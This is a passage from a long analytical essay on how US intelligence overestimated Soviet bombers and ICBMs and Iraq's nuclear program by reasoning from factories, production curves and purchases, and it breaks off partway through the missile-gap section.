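# Overestimating capability from factories and purchases: the bomber gap, the missile gap, Iraq's aluminum tubes and AI computing power

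## From a factory or a purchase to a usable weapon: the steps in the inference

Analysts who cannot count a rival's weapons often infer its military force by measuring factories in aerial photographs, working out production rates, or tracing the metals and machines it orders abroad. A production sign is evidence from factories, floor space, output rates or construction. A procurement sign is evidence from what a state or company buys or tries to buy. Both are upstream evidence, which concerns inputs that exist before the capability does. Downstream evidence concerns the capability itself, such as missiles on their launchers.

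US intelligence agencies have made this kind of inference many times, and on three occasions they badly overestimated another country's capability. In the mid-1950s they expected the Soviet Union to build far more long-range bombers than it ever did (the "bomber gap"). From 1957 to 1961 they expected a rapid build-up of Soviet intercontinental missiles, which came more slowly than they predicted (the "missile gap"). Before the Iraq war of 2003, most agencies took Iraq's attempts to buy aluminum tubes as strong evidence that it was restarting a program to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, which it was not.

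### The chain, with a truck factory as the example

The inference from a factory or a purchase to a weapon that someone means to use has several stages: an input bought or a plant built, then capacity, actual output, deployed force, usable capability and intended use. An analyst needs either an observation or an assumption to move from each stage to the next. To see how much the assumptions matter, suppose that a reconnaissance aircraft photographs a new truck factory in a closed country, and an analyst has to say what it adds to that country's army.

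Capacity is the most a plant could produce. The analyst measures the main hall at 60,000 square metres. The only ratio available for converting floor space into trucks comes from domestic plants, which make one truck a year for every three square metres. That gives 20,000 trucks a year. The analyst assumes that the foreign plant has the same layout, machinery and skill as a domestic one. This is mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival builds, plans or buys as one's own side would. The foreign plant actually has bulkier machines and needs four square metres per truck, so it could make at most 15,000 a year.

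Actual output depends on factors that can't be seen from outside the factory, such as the number of shifts, the supply of engines and the mix of products on the lines. A new plant also takes time to reach its full rate. Without this information, the analyst assumes that the factory runs at full capacity and makes only trucks. In fact, a shortage of engines holds output to 60 percent of capacity, or 9,000 vehicles, and a third of those are tractors, so the factory makes 6,000 trucks. A count of finished trucks in the yard, or of loaded rail wagons leaving the gate, would have made the assumption unnecessary.

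The deployed force consists of the trucks that reach army units. Farms and mines take two thirds of the output, so the army gets 2,000. An analyst who cannot observe the units must assume how the output is divided, and assigning all of it to the army looks like the cautious choice. Usable capability is smaller than the deployed force, because a truck needs tyres, fuel, a driver and a repair shop. A quarter of the army's trucks are idle because they lack these, which leaves 1,500 that can carry anything.

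Intended use is the hardest stage to observe. Those 1,500 trucks might supply an invasion, or they might replace 1,500 worn-out ones and leave the army no stronger. Photographs cannot show which, and analysts have tended to assume an answer without arguing for it. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, recalls that almost all the effort in collection and analysis went to Soviet capabilities, while judgments about intentions were more often assumptions than explicit findings. The agencies also treated Soviet plans as fixed and hardly considered that Soviet leaders might build more or less in response to what the United States did. A factory shows what a government could order, but the government may not have decided yet whether to order it.

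The analyst's figure of 20,000 is thirteen times the true one, although no single assumption was wildly wrong. The worst, that the army takes every truck, was wrong by a factor of three, and the others were wrong by factors of between 1.3 and 1.7. The errors multiplied because each stage of the estimate is multiplied by the next. They would have partly cancelled if some of the guesses had been too low, but the analyst assumed the most that the evidence allowed for every unknown.

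A purchase enters the chain at a different point and raises a different problem. Suppose the analyst has no photograph but learns that the same country is ordering heavy-duty tyres. The invoice gives the quantity, but the analyst can't tell what the tyres are for, because they fit both army trucks and mining trucks. Items like these, which have an ordinary use as well as the suspected one, are called dual-use. The main risk with a production sign is usually a wrong number, whereas with a procurement sign it is that the suspected program does not exist, which would make every later stage of the calculation meaningless.

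Showing that an item could serve the suspected purpose is therefore only weak evidence that it was bought for that purpose. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that Iraq was buying dual-use equipment with potential nuclear uses, but that all of it also had conventional military or industrial uses. None of the reporting tied the equipment to a suspect nuclear site. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission that reviewed the same intelligence, argues that analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in centrifuges and so in effect set aside the evidence that the tubes suited another purpose better.

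### Why upstream evidence attracts analysts, and why it is weak

Upstream evidence is valuable mainly because it comes early. A plant is built years before the force it will supply is ready, and a government that waits for the finished weapons may have no time left to respond. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) likewise argues that once new technologies are in the world, it may be too late to shape their use or to prepare. Large preparations are also hard to hide. A factory needs a roof, a railway siding and a workforce, and an importer needs suppliers, who may reveal the purchase. Preparations to attack follow a similar pattern. According to the CIA's *Strategic Warning*, the most visible signs are large movements of troops and supplies, which often start weeks or months ahead, while the last steps before an attack are harder to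 detect or ambiguous.

Steury (1996), introducing a CIA collection of estimates on Soviet strategic forces, also describes a historical reason. Planners had learned from the Second World War to judge a country less by its standing army than by the strength of its fully mobilized war economy, so intelligence work came to include population, raw materials and industrial plant. That method made sense for a long war of production. It is less obviously right for predicting how many bombers a country will have in three years, since a state can own the plant and leave it half idle.

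This inference is weak because many outcomes fit the same evidence. The photograph of the truck factory is consistent with an output of 20,000 army trucks a year or 1,500, and a sharper photograph of the same roof would not show which is right. More evidence of this kind can make an analyst surer that the plant exists without showing what it produces. How far a piece of evidence should move an estimate depends on how likely that evidence would be if the suspicion were false.

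Analysts can still hardly do without such evidence. Davis (2003), writing for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, distinguishes tactical warning, which looks for a specific incident at a specific time and place, from strategic warning, which has to reach officials well before those details exist. Strategic warning therefore depends on inference, and analysts who demanded downstream proof in every case could not warn early.

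### False alarms and missed warnings

Inferences of this kind can produce a false alarm, which is a warning of a capability that does not exist or is much smaller than stated, or a missed warning, which is a real capability that analysts did not detect or underestimated. The same agencies can make both errors in the same years. Garthoff lists underestimates of Soviet medium bombers and ground troops in the 1950s alongside overestimates of submarines and aircraft carriers. Agencies can also make both errors about the same country. The WMD Commission recounts that in November 1990 US agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated program. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had been much closer than that. The surprise influenced their judgments for years, and in 2002 they raised a false alarm about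 Iraq's nuclear program.

An analyst can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst's decision to raise an alert, using Pearl Harbor as its case. It treats this trade-off as central to the problem and makes it depend on the probability and consequences of each error. Cold War estimators seldom stated the trade-off so explicitly. Garthoff writes that they leaned toward the worst plausible case because they believed an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance.

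That belief understates the harm a false alarm does. Davis compares the official to a householder who pays for locks and lighting without knowing whether a burglar will ever come, and who has other uses for the money. Officials also remember warnings of events that never happened, and Davis gives this as one reason they reject sound warnings or delay acting on them.

### National Intelligence Estimates and their dissents

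The judgments in all three cases reached the president and his advisers through National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which are formal joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies. Steury explains that "estimate" meant the contents were in some degree speculative, and "national" meant the agencies had either agreed or dissented knowingly. The first NIE dates from 1950. For the next two decades, a board of senior officers, many of them academics, wrote the estimates from material that the agencies contributed. Officers from each agency then argued over the draft in a series of meetings, and the agency heads met to clear the final text. The Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and also presided over the other agencies, chaired this final meeting.

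The Director had the final say over the estimate, a rule that Kent (1976) describes in *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* and had helped to apply as chairman of the board. The other intelligence chiefs could try to persuade the Director but could not outvote him, even with a clear majority, and he could not make them agree. An agency that still disagreed had a formal right to record its view, normally in a footnote that named the dissenting chief by office. The main text of an NIE is therefore the Director's judgment, not an average of the agencies' opinions or the result of a vote, and readers have to check the footnotes to see how far the agencies disagreed.

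Custom gave dissenters wide latitude. One director remarked that a footnote could contain the Lord's Prayer if its author wished. But dissenters could not boast of having been right before or question their colleagues' sanity. When one of them wanted a footnote of several hundred words beside the conclusions at the front, the chairman made him shorten it and refer readers to the full version further back. President Eisenhower took the system seriously. At a briefing on Soviet military power, an Air Force general told him that he disagreed with one finding. Eisenhower asked whether a footnote recorded this. None did, so he had the Director withdraw the paper and take it through the agencies again. No other service shared the general's view, and it went into a footnote.

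Only a few of the agencies matter here. The CIA drafted the estimates and had its own economists studying Soviet military industry. The intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force each had primary responsibility for military intelligence in its own field. Through most of the 1950s, the estimates of Soviet forces were based on the branches' contributions, which CIA drafters modified. Steury notes that when the CIA began to contest the services' conclusions, it first did so on economic grounds, so factories were one of the subjects on which a civilian agency could challenge a military one. The services kept their right to dissent even after the Pentagon acquired a joint Defense Intelligence Agency in 1961. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) serves the secretary of state. The Department of Energy (DOE), which took the Atomic Energy Commission's seat in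 1977, contributes technical knowledge of nuclear matters, including the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

None of these is designed to be disinterested. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) notes that agency perspectives can shape an NIE's conclusions, for instance when a judgment about a threat has significant implications for the size and make-up of US forces. A dissent isn't necessarily accurate either. On Soviet missiles, the Army and Navy dissented with lower estimates and came closer to the truth, while the Air Force dissented with a higher estimate and was further off than anyone.

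In 1973 the Director replaced the old board with National Intelligence Officers, each responsible for a region or subject. Officials told the Senate committee that an NIE typically takes three to six months. The one on Iraq took less than three weeks, from the Director's instruction on or before September 12, 2002 to approval on October 1. The agencies' analysts met once, for a full day, to discuss the draft, and no panel of outside experts read it.

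Its dissents appear in the declassified *Key Judgments* (2002) of the U.S. Intelligence Community, some much more prominently than others. DOE's disagreement about the aluminum tubes is one sentence in parentheses. INR has a separate statement at the end covering the tubes and the nuclear program as a whole. The main text said that small unmanned aircraft were probably intended to carry biological weapons. The Air Force's intelligence director agreed that they could carry biological agents but thought their small size suggested that their main role was reconnaissance. He disputed only their intended use, the last stage of the chain.

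Readers of the classified estimate could see and weigh these objections, but the public was less able to. The unclassified version repeatedly left out dissents and qualifying words and stated hedged conclusions as fact, according to the Senate committee findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

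## The bomber gap: estimating a fleet from factory space and production curves

The earliest of the three overestimates concerned heavy bombers, the aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union to North America. The Soviet air force's two new types in the mid-1950s were the M-4, a four-engined jet that Western analysts called the Bison, and the Tu-95, a turboprop they called the Bear. Between 1955 and 1957 the US agencies came to expect 700 to 800 of these bombers in service by about 1960. According to Garthoff, the Soviet air force never had more than 150, plus 50 that it used as tankers for in-flight refueling. Declassified estimates and working papers show how the agencies arrived at the larger number and how they gave it up.

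### Ten bombers over Moscow

Until 1955 the agencies thought a Soviet intercontinental bomber force would grow slowly. In a 1954 estimate they forecast about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. They assumed that Soviet designers would advance in stages from the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, to something like the B-52, much as American designers had. The Bison, first shown publicly at the May Day parade of 1954, did not fit that schedule.

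The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes the Moscow air displays of 1955. The same ten Bisons seem to have flown around the reviewing stand in different formations, and foreign observers thought they had seen at least twenty. Those ten were apparently all the Bisons that existed.

The Soviet trick had doubled the count, and analysts then doubled it again to allow for aircraft that were under repair or waiting for parts. If about half of an air force's aircraft can fly on a given day, twenty in the air imply forty in the inventory. That rule is sensible for a display by ordinary squadrons, but it fails when a government has made a special effort to get its whole production run into the air. In that case, the right multiplier is one.

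Accounts of the display differ. The CIA history places it on Aviation Day in one passage and on May Day in another. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), a total of ten Bears and Bisons passed the stand six times in July. Two passes fit the estimates better than six, since the agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had only about 40 Bisons at the end of the year.

Forty bombers were not a large force, but the production rate they implied alarmed analysts. Analysts had first seen the type in May 1954, so if there were 40 a year later, the factory had to be making more than three a month. Ten would have meant fewer than one a month. In July 1955 three Bears appeared at the Tushino air show, and analysts concluded that the Soviet Union was building Bears in series as well.

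In March 1956 the agencies set out a new forecast in NIE 11-56, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956). They estimated that operational units had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears on 1 January 1956, though they called the evidence for the Bears tenuous. They expected Soviet factories to have produced about 700 Bisons and 460 Bears by mid-1959, which would give operational units 400 and 300. The figure for Bisons alone was four times what they had forecast in 1954 for all jet heavy bombers at the same date.

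The agencies derived these numbers from what they thought Soviet industry could produce and Soviet planners would require. They reasoned that Soviet leaders had to be able to strike American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft to do it, and would therefore put substantial effort into long-range bombers. The agencies admitted that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the planned size of the force as confidently as they wanted. As with the truck factory, they used a figure for capacity and an assumption about intentions in place of a figure for output.

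### Measuring Plant 23

The only factory known to make Bisons was Airframe Plant 23 at Fili, less than four nautical miles west of the Kremlin. CIA analysts could not enter it, and until mid-1956 they had no recent aerial photographs of it. The CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1957), one of a series of studies of Soviet aircraft plants, describes how they measured it.

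They started from vertical photographs that German aircraft had taken in September 1942. The roofs measured about 2.1 million square feet. Because the roofs didn't show how many storeys each building had, they used reports from German prisoners of war who had been at the plant, along with photographs taken from the ground, to work out the area of the upper floors. This added 280,000 square feet. Since 1954 observers had also reported three large new buildings, which added another 420,000. The total came to 2.8 million square feet, enough to make Fili one of the five largest Soviet airframe plants. Final assembly took place in the middle section of one building, which measured 480 feet by 400, or about 190,000 square feet, some 7 percent of the plant's total floor space.

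The analysts acknowledged that they did not know the assembly hall's interior layout and had no current information on the older part of the plant, where the uses of the buildings had changed since the prisoners left. They connected two of the new buildings with the Bison mainly because their construction had begun at nearly the same time as Bison production was first reported, and they called the connection tentative.

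This study came out in October 1957 and still relied on fifteen-year-old German film, although an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft had photographed Fili fifteen months earlier. Secrecy probably explains this. *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1998) reports that the agency's security office considered U-2 information too sensitive for CIA publications, and that many analysts who needed it had no access to it.

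Floor space limits only how many aircraft a plant can work on at the same time. A plant with room for six bombers in its assembly hall can deliver six a month if each one spends a month there, but only two a month if each one spends three. An analyst has to learn the assembly time from another source.

### What a production curve assumes

The other source was American industry. The CIA's *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc*, dated 20 July 1956, reported that analysts were making greater use of a new method based on the production experience of US aircraft makers since the Second World War. It described new Soviet fighters as advancing along an "estimated production acceleration curve."

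A production curve shows how many aircraft of a new type a factory builds each month after series production begins. The curve rises partly because workers get faster with practice. American aircraft makers had found before the Second World War that the labour needed for one airframe fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. If the first takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth about 51,000, so by then the same workforce can build aircraft almost twice as fast. Managers also add workers, tools and shifts. The curve flattens when the plant reaches its planned peak.

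A common way to write a curve of this shape is the logistic formula:

r(t) = R / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here r is output per month, t is the number of months since production began, R is the peak rate, m is the month in which output reaches half the peak, and k sets how steeply output climbs. If a plant peaks at 12 bombers a month, reaches half that rate after a year and has a k of 0.3, it builds about 5 bombers in its first six months and 144 in its first two years.

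Now suppose an analyst has seen only the first 5 bombers. If the analyst assumes that production will follow this curve, the forecast is 144 after two years. If the plant instead stays at its sixth-month rate of about 1.7 bombers a month, the total will be 36. The two forecasts rest on the same observations and differ by a factor of four only because the first assumes that output will accelerate.

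That assumption depends on several others. The foreign workforce has to learn about as fast as an American one, the design has to stay fixed, and engines and other parts have to arrive on time. Above all, someone must have ordered enough aircraft to justify the peak rate. Applying a curve from an American program that went into large-scale production assumes such an order.

CIA analysts had some reason to apply the method to the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Monthly Report* (1956) lists a memorandum titled "USSR Schedules Aircraft Production on 'Learning Curve' Basis" among the aircraft branch's work for October 1956. But a Soviet factory manager who planned along a learning curve still needed an order for hundreds of bombers, as an American manager did.

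A smooth production curve was also a poor fit for the Bison because the bomber's design was still changing. The CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (NIE 11-4-57, 1957) stated that the Soviet Union had apparently settled on an improved production model only in mid-1956, with a new bombing and navigation system and equipment for refueling in flight. The agencies thought larger-scale production might be waiting for more powerful engines.

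### Counting bombers at the factory

The July 1956 paper also contained evidence of actual output that conflicted with the projections. The CIA analysts estimated that Plant 23 had built 56 Bisons by the end of June: 2 in 1954, 25 in 1955, 13 in the first quarter of 1956 and 16 in the second. They had already cut their figure for the period through 1955, partly because observers had seen so few Bisons at the plant. A footnote, based on evidence that arrived too late for the main estimate, said the total was probably no more than about 35. It also said the plant had possibly built fewer than ten in the first half of 1956, compared with 29 in the main estimate.

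These figures also contradicted the March NIE, which had estimated that 40 Bisons and 35 Bears were in operational units on 1 January 1956. According to the July estimate, Soviet factories had built at most 27 Bisons and 6 Bears by that date.

Observers could check the output of Plant 23 because it was in Moscow and finished aircraft flew out from an airfield next to it. Analysts used the same kind of evidence at Plant 30, another Moscow factory. No delivery flights of its light bomber had taken place there since February 1956, so they inferred that production of the type had probably ended.

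The agencies still kept the large forecast. NIE 11-4-56, the annual survey from mid-1956, projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in operational units by mid-1957 and about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960.

In the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (May 1957), the board that drafted the national estimates compared this projection with observed deliveries and concluded that Soviet units probably had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. The projection was at least twice this estimate for Bisons and more than three times it for Bears. The board treated the delivery counts as minimums, since observers can miss a flight, and it mentioned inconclusive evidence that production at Plant 23 was at last increasing.

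Board members agreed that the forecast of 800 was now in doubt, but they advised against correcting it immediately. They argued that several more months of evidence would allow a better estimate of the future force, and they did not want to revise the bomber figures separately from the other military forecasts. In March the CIA's *Downward Revision of Estimates on Soviet BISON Strength* (1957) had gone to the Director of Central Intelligence, with a copy for the agency's legislative counsel, which suggests that officials already expected questions from Congress.

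### The first U-2 flights and the story of the thirty Bisons

The U-2 flew above 69,000 feet, higher than Soviet fighters could reach in 1956. On 4 July 1956, one took off from Wiesbaden, West Germany, on the first U-2 flight over the Soviet Union. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, it crossed Poland and Belorussia, flew north to Leningrad and returned over the Baltic republics. The Leningrad shipyards were the main target, but the route also crossed several major military airfields so that analysts could count Bisons.

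The next day's flight went more than 200 kilometres beyond Moscow and photographed the Fili plant and Ramenskoye, where the Soviet Union tested its Bisons. Three more flights followed on 9 and 10 July, but a broken camera shutter ruined much of the film from one. The White House then stopped the flights because the Soviet government had protested.

At the time, the Air Force was claiming that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons. The July photographs covered nine long-range bomber bases and showed no Bisons at any of them. In November 1956 the CIA began to issue new Bison production figures based on the photographs, without revealing their source. Some members of Congress, who knew nothing of the U-2, suspected that the White House had ordered lower numbers to hold down military spending.

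Pedlow and Welzenbach, who had full access to CIA records, report no Bisons at the nine bases. Popular accounts often say instead that an early U-2 photographed some 30 Bisons on a single airfield, and that analysts multiplied that number by the number of Soviet bomber bases, not realizing that they were looking at nearly the whole fleet. But such a photograph should have raised the estimates, and the new estimates based on the photographs were lower than the old ones. Thirty would also have been almost every Bison in existence in July 1956.

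A group of Bisons may have been parked at another airfield, such as the test field at Ramenskoye. But the usual story, in which a photograph inflated the estimate, is best dropped.

The absence of Bisons at nine bases was only weak evidence that the fleet was small. According to the CIA's March 1956 estimate, the agencies had identified about 25 airfields as home bases for long-range bombers. If the Soviet air force had kept 100 Bisons at three of them, a random choice of nine bases would have had about a one in four chance of missing all three. If it had spread the Bisons over ten bases, the chance of missing them all would have been about one in 400. Analysts did not know how concentrated the fleet was, so the photographs alone could not establish its size. They were more convincing because they agreed with the low counts at Fili.

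Those counts also preceded the first flight over the Soviet Union. The CIA's July 1956 figures reflected its judgment as of 25 June, nine days before the flight, and by then it had reduced its estimate of Bisons built through 1955 to a maximum of 27. Pedlow and Welzenbach credit the photointerpreters with ending the controversy over Soviet bomber strength. They may be right about the claim that almost 100 Bisons already existed, but forecasts of the future force stayed far too high for more than another year.

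### How the forecast fell

NIE 11-4-57, which the agencies completed in November 1957, cited "unusually good evidence" indicating that Plant 23 had built 65 Bisons by the middle of the year. Less extensive evidence suggested that about 50 Bears had been built. On this basis, the agencies estimated that operational units had about 50 Bisons and 40 Bears.

The agencies nevertheless gave a range of 90 to 150 heavy bombers and tankers for mid-1957. Some evidence suggested that units might already have 90 Bisons, which would mean a second, unknown factory was making them. There was "almost no evidence" for such a factory, according to the CIA text. The higher figure for Bears, 60, also lacked good evidence.

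For mid-1960 they forecast 400 to 600 aircraft. Even the lower end required adding about 310 aircraft to operational units within three years, when total known production at the time of the forecast was about 115. The intelligence chiefs of the Army and the Joint Staff objected in a footnote that even the lower figures implied an increase in production that was not yet evident. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought the forecast was too low. He held that all 400 to 600 would be bombers, and that another 300 to 500 aircraft would be serving as tankers by mid-1961.

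The main text of the same estimate contains a good argument for a much smaller number. Its drafters thought a deliberate Soviet choice was a more likely reason for the low production than technical trouble. Soviet planners might have judged that general war was unlikely in the next few years and that a large heavy-bomber program would be very expensive. They already had medium bombers that could reach the United States on one-way missions in an emergency, and they expected better weapons within a few years. If the drafters were right, production did not have to rise at all. Yet their forecast of at least 400 required a steep rise. The estimators' habit of assuming the worst probably explains part of the mismatch.

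In January 1958 the agencies acknowledged in their own review, the CIA's *Validity Study and Post Mortem on NIE 11-4-57*, that the 1956 estimate had projected too rapid a build-up of heavy bombers and too few jet medium bombers. The estimate had also somewhat overstated the performance of certain long-range types.

The larger drop came with the next annual estimate. John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House staff member, compared the old and new figures for his superior in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. He wrote that the agencies now believed the Soviet Union had probably decided within the last year or so to forgo a rapid build-up with its present heavy bombers. They forecast 100 to 200 heavy bombers for 1960 and 200 to 300 for 1962.

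| Estimate | What the agencies estimated | Their figure | Later count or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, March 1956 (NIE 11-56) | In units, 1 January 1956 | 40 Bisons, 35 Bears | At most 27 Bisons and 6 Bears built by then |
| CIA, March 1956 (NIE 11-56) | In units, mid-1959 | 400 Bisons, 300 Bears | Never more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 tankers |
| CIA, July 1956 | Bisons built by the end of June 1956 | 56 | Probably no more than about 35 |
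| NIE 11-4-56, mid-1956 | In units, mid-1957 | 90 Bisons, 130 Bears | 35–45 Bisons, 30–40 Bears |
| NIE 11-4-56, mid-1956 | Heavy bombers in units, mid-1960 | About 800 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| CIA, November 1957 (NIE 11-4-57) | Heavy bombers and tankers, mid-1960 | 400–600 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| NIE 11-4-58, in Eisenhower's summary | Heavy bombers and tankers, 1960 | 100–200 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |

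Soviet factories built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. According to the CIA history, Soviet leaders apparently never considered the aircraft satisfactory, and about half had left service as bombers by the end of the 1960s. The Bear was much more successful, with about 100 serving in the long-range force throughout the Cold War.

None of these documents shows that the agencies badly overestimated what Soviet aircraft plants could have built. In 1957 the agencies had evidence that other plants capable of producing heavy bombers were still making the medium-range Badger, or were preparing to make transports or tankers. The capacity was probably real, and the Soviet government was using it for other aircraft. Analysts went wrong by assuming that factories able to build hundreds of heavy bombers would receive orders for them. By the late 1950s Soviet leaders had decided to concentrate on intercontinental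 missiles instead.

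## The missile gap: estimating a force whose factory could not be found

Analysts could measure the Bison's factory and count the aircraft that left it, but they could do neither for the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Between December 1957 and the summer of 1961, the US agencies forecast a Soviet force of hundreds of ICBMs, but in mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four operational launchers. When they made these forecasts, the agencies had not identified a factory that made ICBMs in quantity, or positively identified any launch site other than the test range.

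The alarm began on 26 August 1957, when the Soviet government announced that it had tested an ICBM. On 4 October a rocket from the same range put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird trace the "missile gap" to a comparison between the planned American force and an estimate of the Soviet one. Fred Kaplan, in a history excerpted in the same volume, writes that the United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

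### What the agencies knew

In February 1961 Sherman Kent, whose board drafted the national estimates, dictated a draft note to prepare the Director of Central Intelligence for briefings in Congress. In it, he separated what the agencies knew about the missile itself from what they knew about the number of missiles. The note is in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

Kent was confident about the missile. US stations monitored the test firings, and U-2 aircraft had photographed the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. He believed that the agencies had detected nearly every successful launch. Analysts could work out the missile's range, propulsion and guidance from radar tracks and intercepted telemetry, the instrument readings that a missile radios to the ground. In the 1960 National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the agencies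 judged that the missile could carry a 6,000-pound warhead about 6,500 nautical miles. They expected half the warheads to land within about three nautical miles of the target. Later evidence confirmed the warhead's weight.

Kent wrote that production and deployment were "very different ground". The evidence was so fragmentary that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but they felt they had to give them because the ICBM was the one threat to US security that the country could not counter.

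### The first figure: 500 missiles

The first large figure appeared in a special estimate of December 1957, two months after Sputnik. The CIA (1957) and the other agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready for use at some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could have 100 about a year after that and 500 two or at most three years after the prototypes, so between mid-1960 and mid-1962. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who reviewed the estimates in 1968, gave the date for 500 as mid-1960 to mid-1961, and Garthoff gives it as mid-1961.

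The agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to make ICBMs in quantity, and they did not know which factories would make them. They stated that they had chosen the figure of 500 missiles arbitrarily, to test whether the Soviet economy could support such a program. They assumed that output would rise over 10 to 14 months from six or seven missiles a month, in the development stage, to 40. Factories might have to make more than 700 missiles for 500 to reach the launching sites, because the others would go to testing, training and reserves. The agencies then estimated the cost of four ways of basing the force, at between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, and concluded that the Soviet Union could afford any of them.

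This was a reasonable way to find out what the Soviet economy could support. But the agencies also circulated their conclusions without the supporting discussion. There they wrote that the Soviet Union could probably field 500 ICBMs and would seek a "substantial" capability as fast as it could. A footnote defined "substantial" as 500. A reader could combine these statements into a forecast that the Soviet Union would build 500 ICBMs as fast as it could, although nobody had found any sign of a plan to build that many.

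Kaplan finds the same figure in an estimate from the month before. He argues that Air Force analysts had replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the old number. He may be right, since the agencies did not explain in December why they had picked 500, but the document does not confirm it.

### Inferring a factory from test firings

In January 1960 Allen Dulles, the Director, faced a hostile Senate hearing about why the estimates had changed. According to a once-classified history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, reprinted by Bird and Bird, he came away angry and had the agencies re-examine all their evidence. One working group covered the evidence on production and another the evidence on deployment. The production group's report was the Guided Missile and Astronautics Intelligence Committee's *Evaluation of Evidence on Soviet ICBM Production*, dated 8 April 1960. The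 CIA, the three armed services and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to it.

The group could not identify a plant that made ICBMs in series. It knew of Plant 88, the main Soviet center for missile research, at Kaliningrad near Moscow, and thought this plant had probably built the first test missiles. In earlier missile programs, Soviet planners had developed a weapon at one plant and handed production to another. The group therefore expected a second factory, and it found "strong indirect evidence" that at least one must exist.

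Most of this evidence came from Tyuratam. By 1 April 1960, Soviet crews had fired 41 large rockets there: 30 ICBMs and 11 space launchers. They fired only eight of the ICBMs by the end of 1958 and the other 22 in the next fifteen months. In the second half of 1959 the rate reached 1.5 to 2 a month. The group reasoned that a development plant could not have sustained that rate. Allowing for missiles used in other ways, the group inferred an output of at least three a month. It concluded "with considerable confidence" that a series plant had been delivering ICBMs for operational use since the second half of 1959.

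Three missiles a month is a low rate on which to base that conclusion. In the CIA's December 1957 estimate, the agencies had assumed that the development stage alone could yield six or seven a month. If so, the test range did not need a second supplier. Supplying the test range also would not show that a factory was in series production, which the group defined as making missiles mainly for operational units, and nobody had identified such a unit. The Army's intelligence chief raised this objection in August, saying he saw no evidence that Soviet factories had built more ICBMs than research and development required.

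### Rail cars, factory halls and flights

The committee's working group also looked for signs of the factory in the rail cars that might carry its missiles. It expected the largest section of the missile to be too long for a standard 45-foot freight car. U-2 photographs of Tyuratam showed cars about 80 feet long. There were seven in the missile checkout area in 1957 and 27 in 1959. Another 15 stood beside two aircraft plants at Kuybyshev, on the Volga. In 1958 a Western attaché saw a long passenger car at Plant 88 with sheets of metal behind its windows.

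These sightings were weak evidence, because the aerial photographs were not sharp enough to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars. Long cars could carry workers to the launch pad or parts to an aircraft plant, and in two other cities they stood near factories that built railway cars. The group kept the 80-foot car on its list of possible signs of missile transport but called it inconclusive.

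Tall factory halls were also an unreliable sign of missile production. Assembling a missile upright requires a hall higher than its tallest stage, and eight Soviet aircraft plants had built high halls since 1945. But those plants needed them for large aircraft such as the Bear bomber, which required a building about 75 feet high. American manufacturers assembled their missiles lying flat, as German manufacturers had done with the V-2 rocket, so a missile factory might not have a high hall at all.

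Even if analysts had found the factory, its floor space could have given them only an upper limit on output, as at the Bison plant. To calculate that limit, they would also have needed the missile's dimensions and the time it took to assemble and test each one. In the United States, this took 87 working days for an Atlas and 110 for a Titan, a newer ICBM.

Flights to and from the test range offered a clue to the factory's location. Kuybyshev had the most after Moscow. Moscow's flights rose from about 275 in 1957 to 650 in 1958, then fell to about 450 in 1959, although testing was busiest that year. The group suggested that a series plant in another city might have taken over from the Moscow designers, so a drop in flights could count as evidence of more production.

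The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, supplied the only direct testimony. In November 1958 he said that ICBM production had been "successfully set up", and two months later he said that serial production was organized. Analysts inferred from the tense of his Russian verbs that the factory was ready in November but had not yet begun deliveries. In the 1960 missile estimate, the agencies wrote that the rising rate of test firings made Khrushchev's claim more credible. The working group found his claims consistent with what it had inferred from the firings. This agreement was weak support, because a leader exaggerating his force would also have made such claims during a successful test program.

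### From missiles fired to missiles built

To find a way to estimate production from test firings, the group compared the number of missiles fired with the number built in three American programs, Atlas and the shorter-range Thor and Jupiter. The ratio fluctuated in the first years, but in the third year of each program the cumulative ratio settled at about one missile fired for every 2.5 built. Under US plans, it would approach one to three in the fourth year. American operational units had received their first missiles after about 15 to 20 had been fired and 40 to 50 built.

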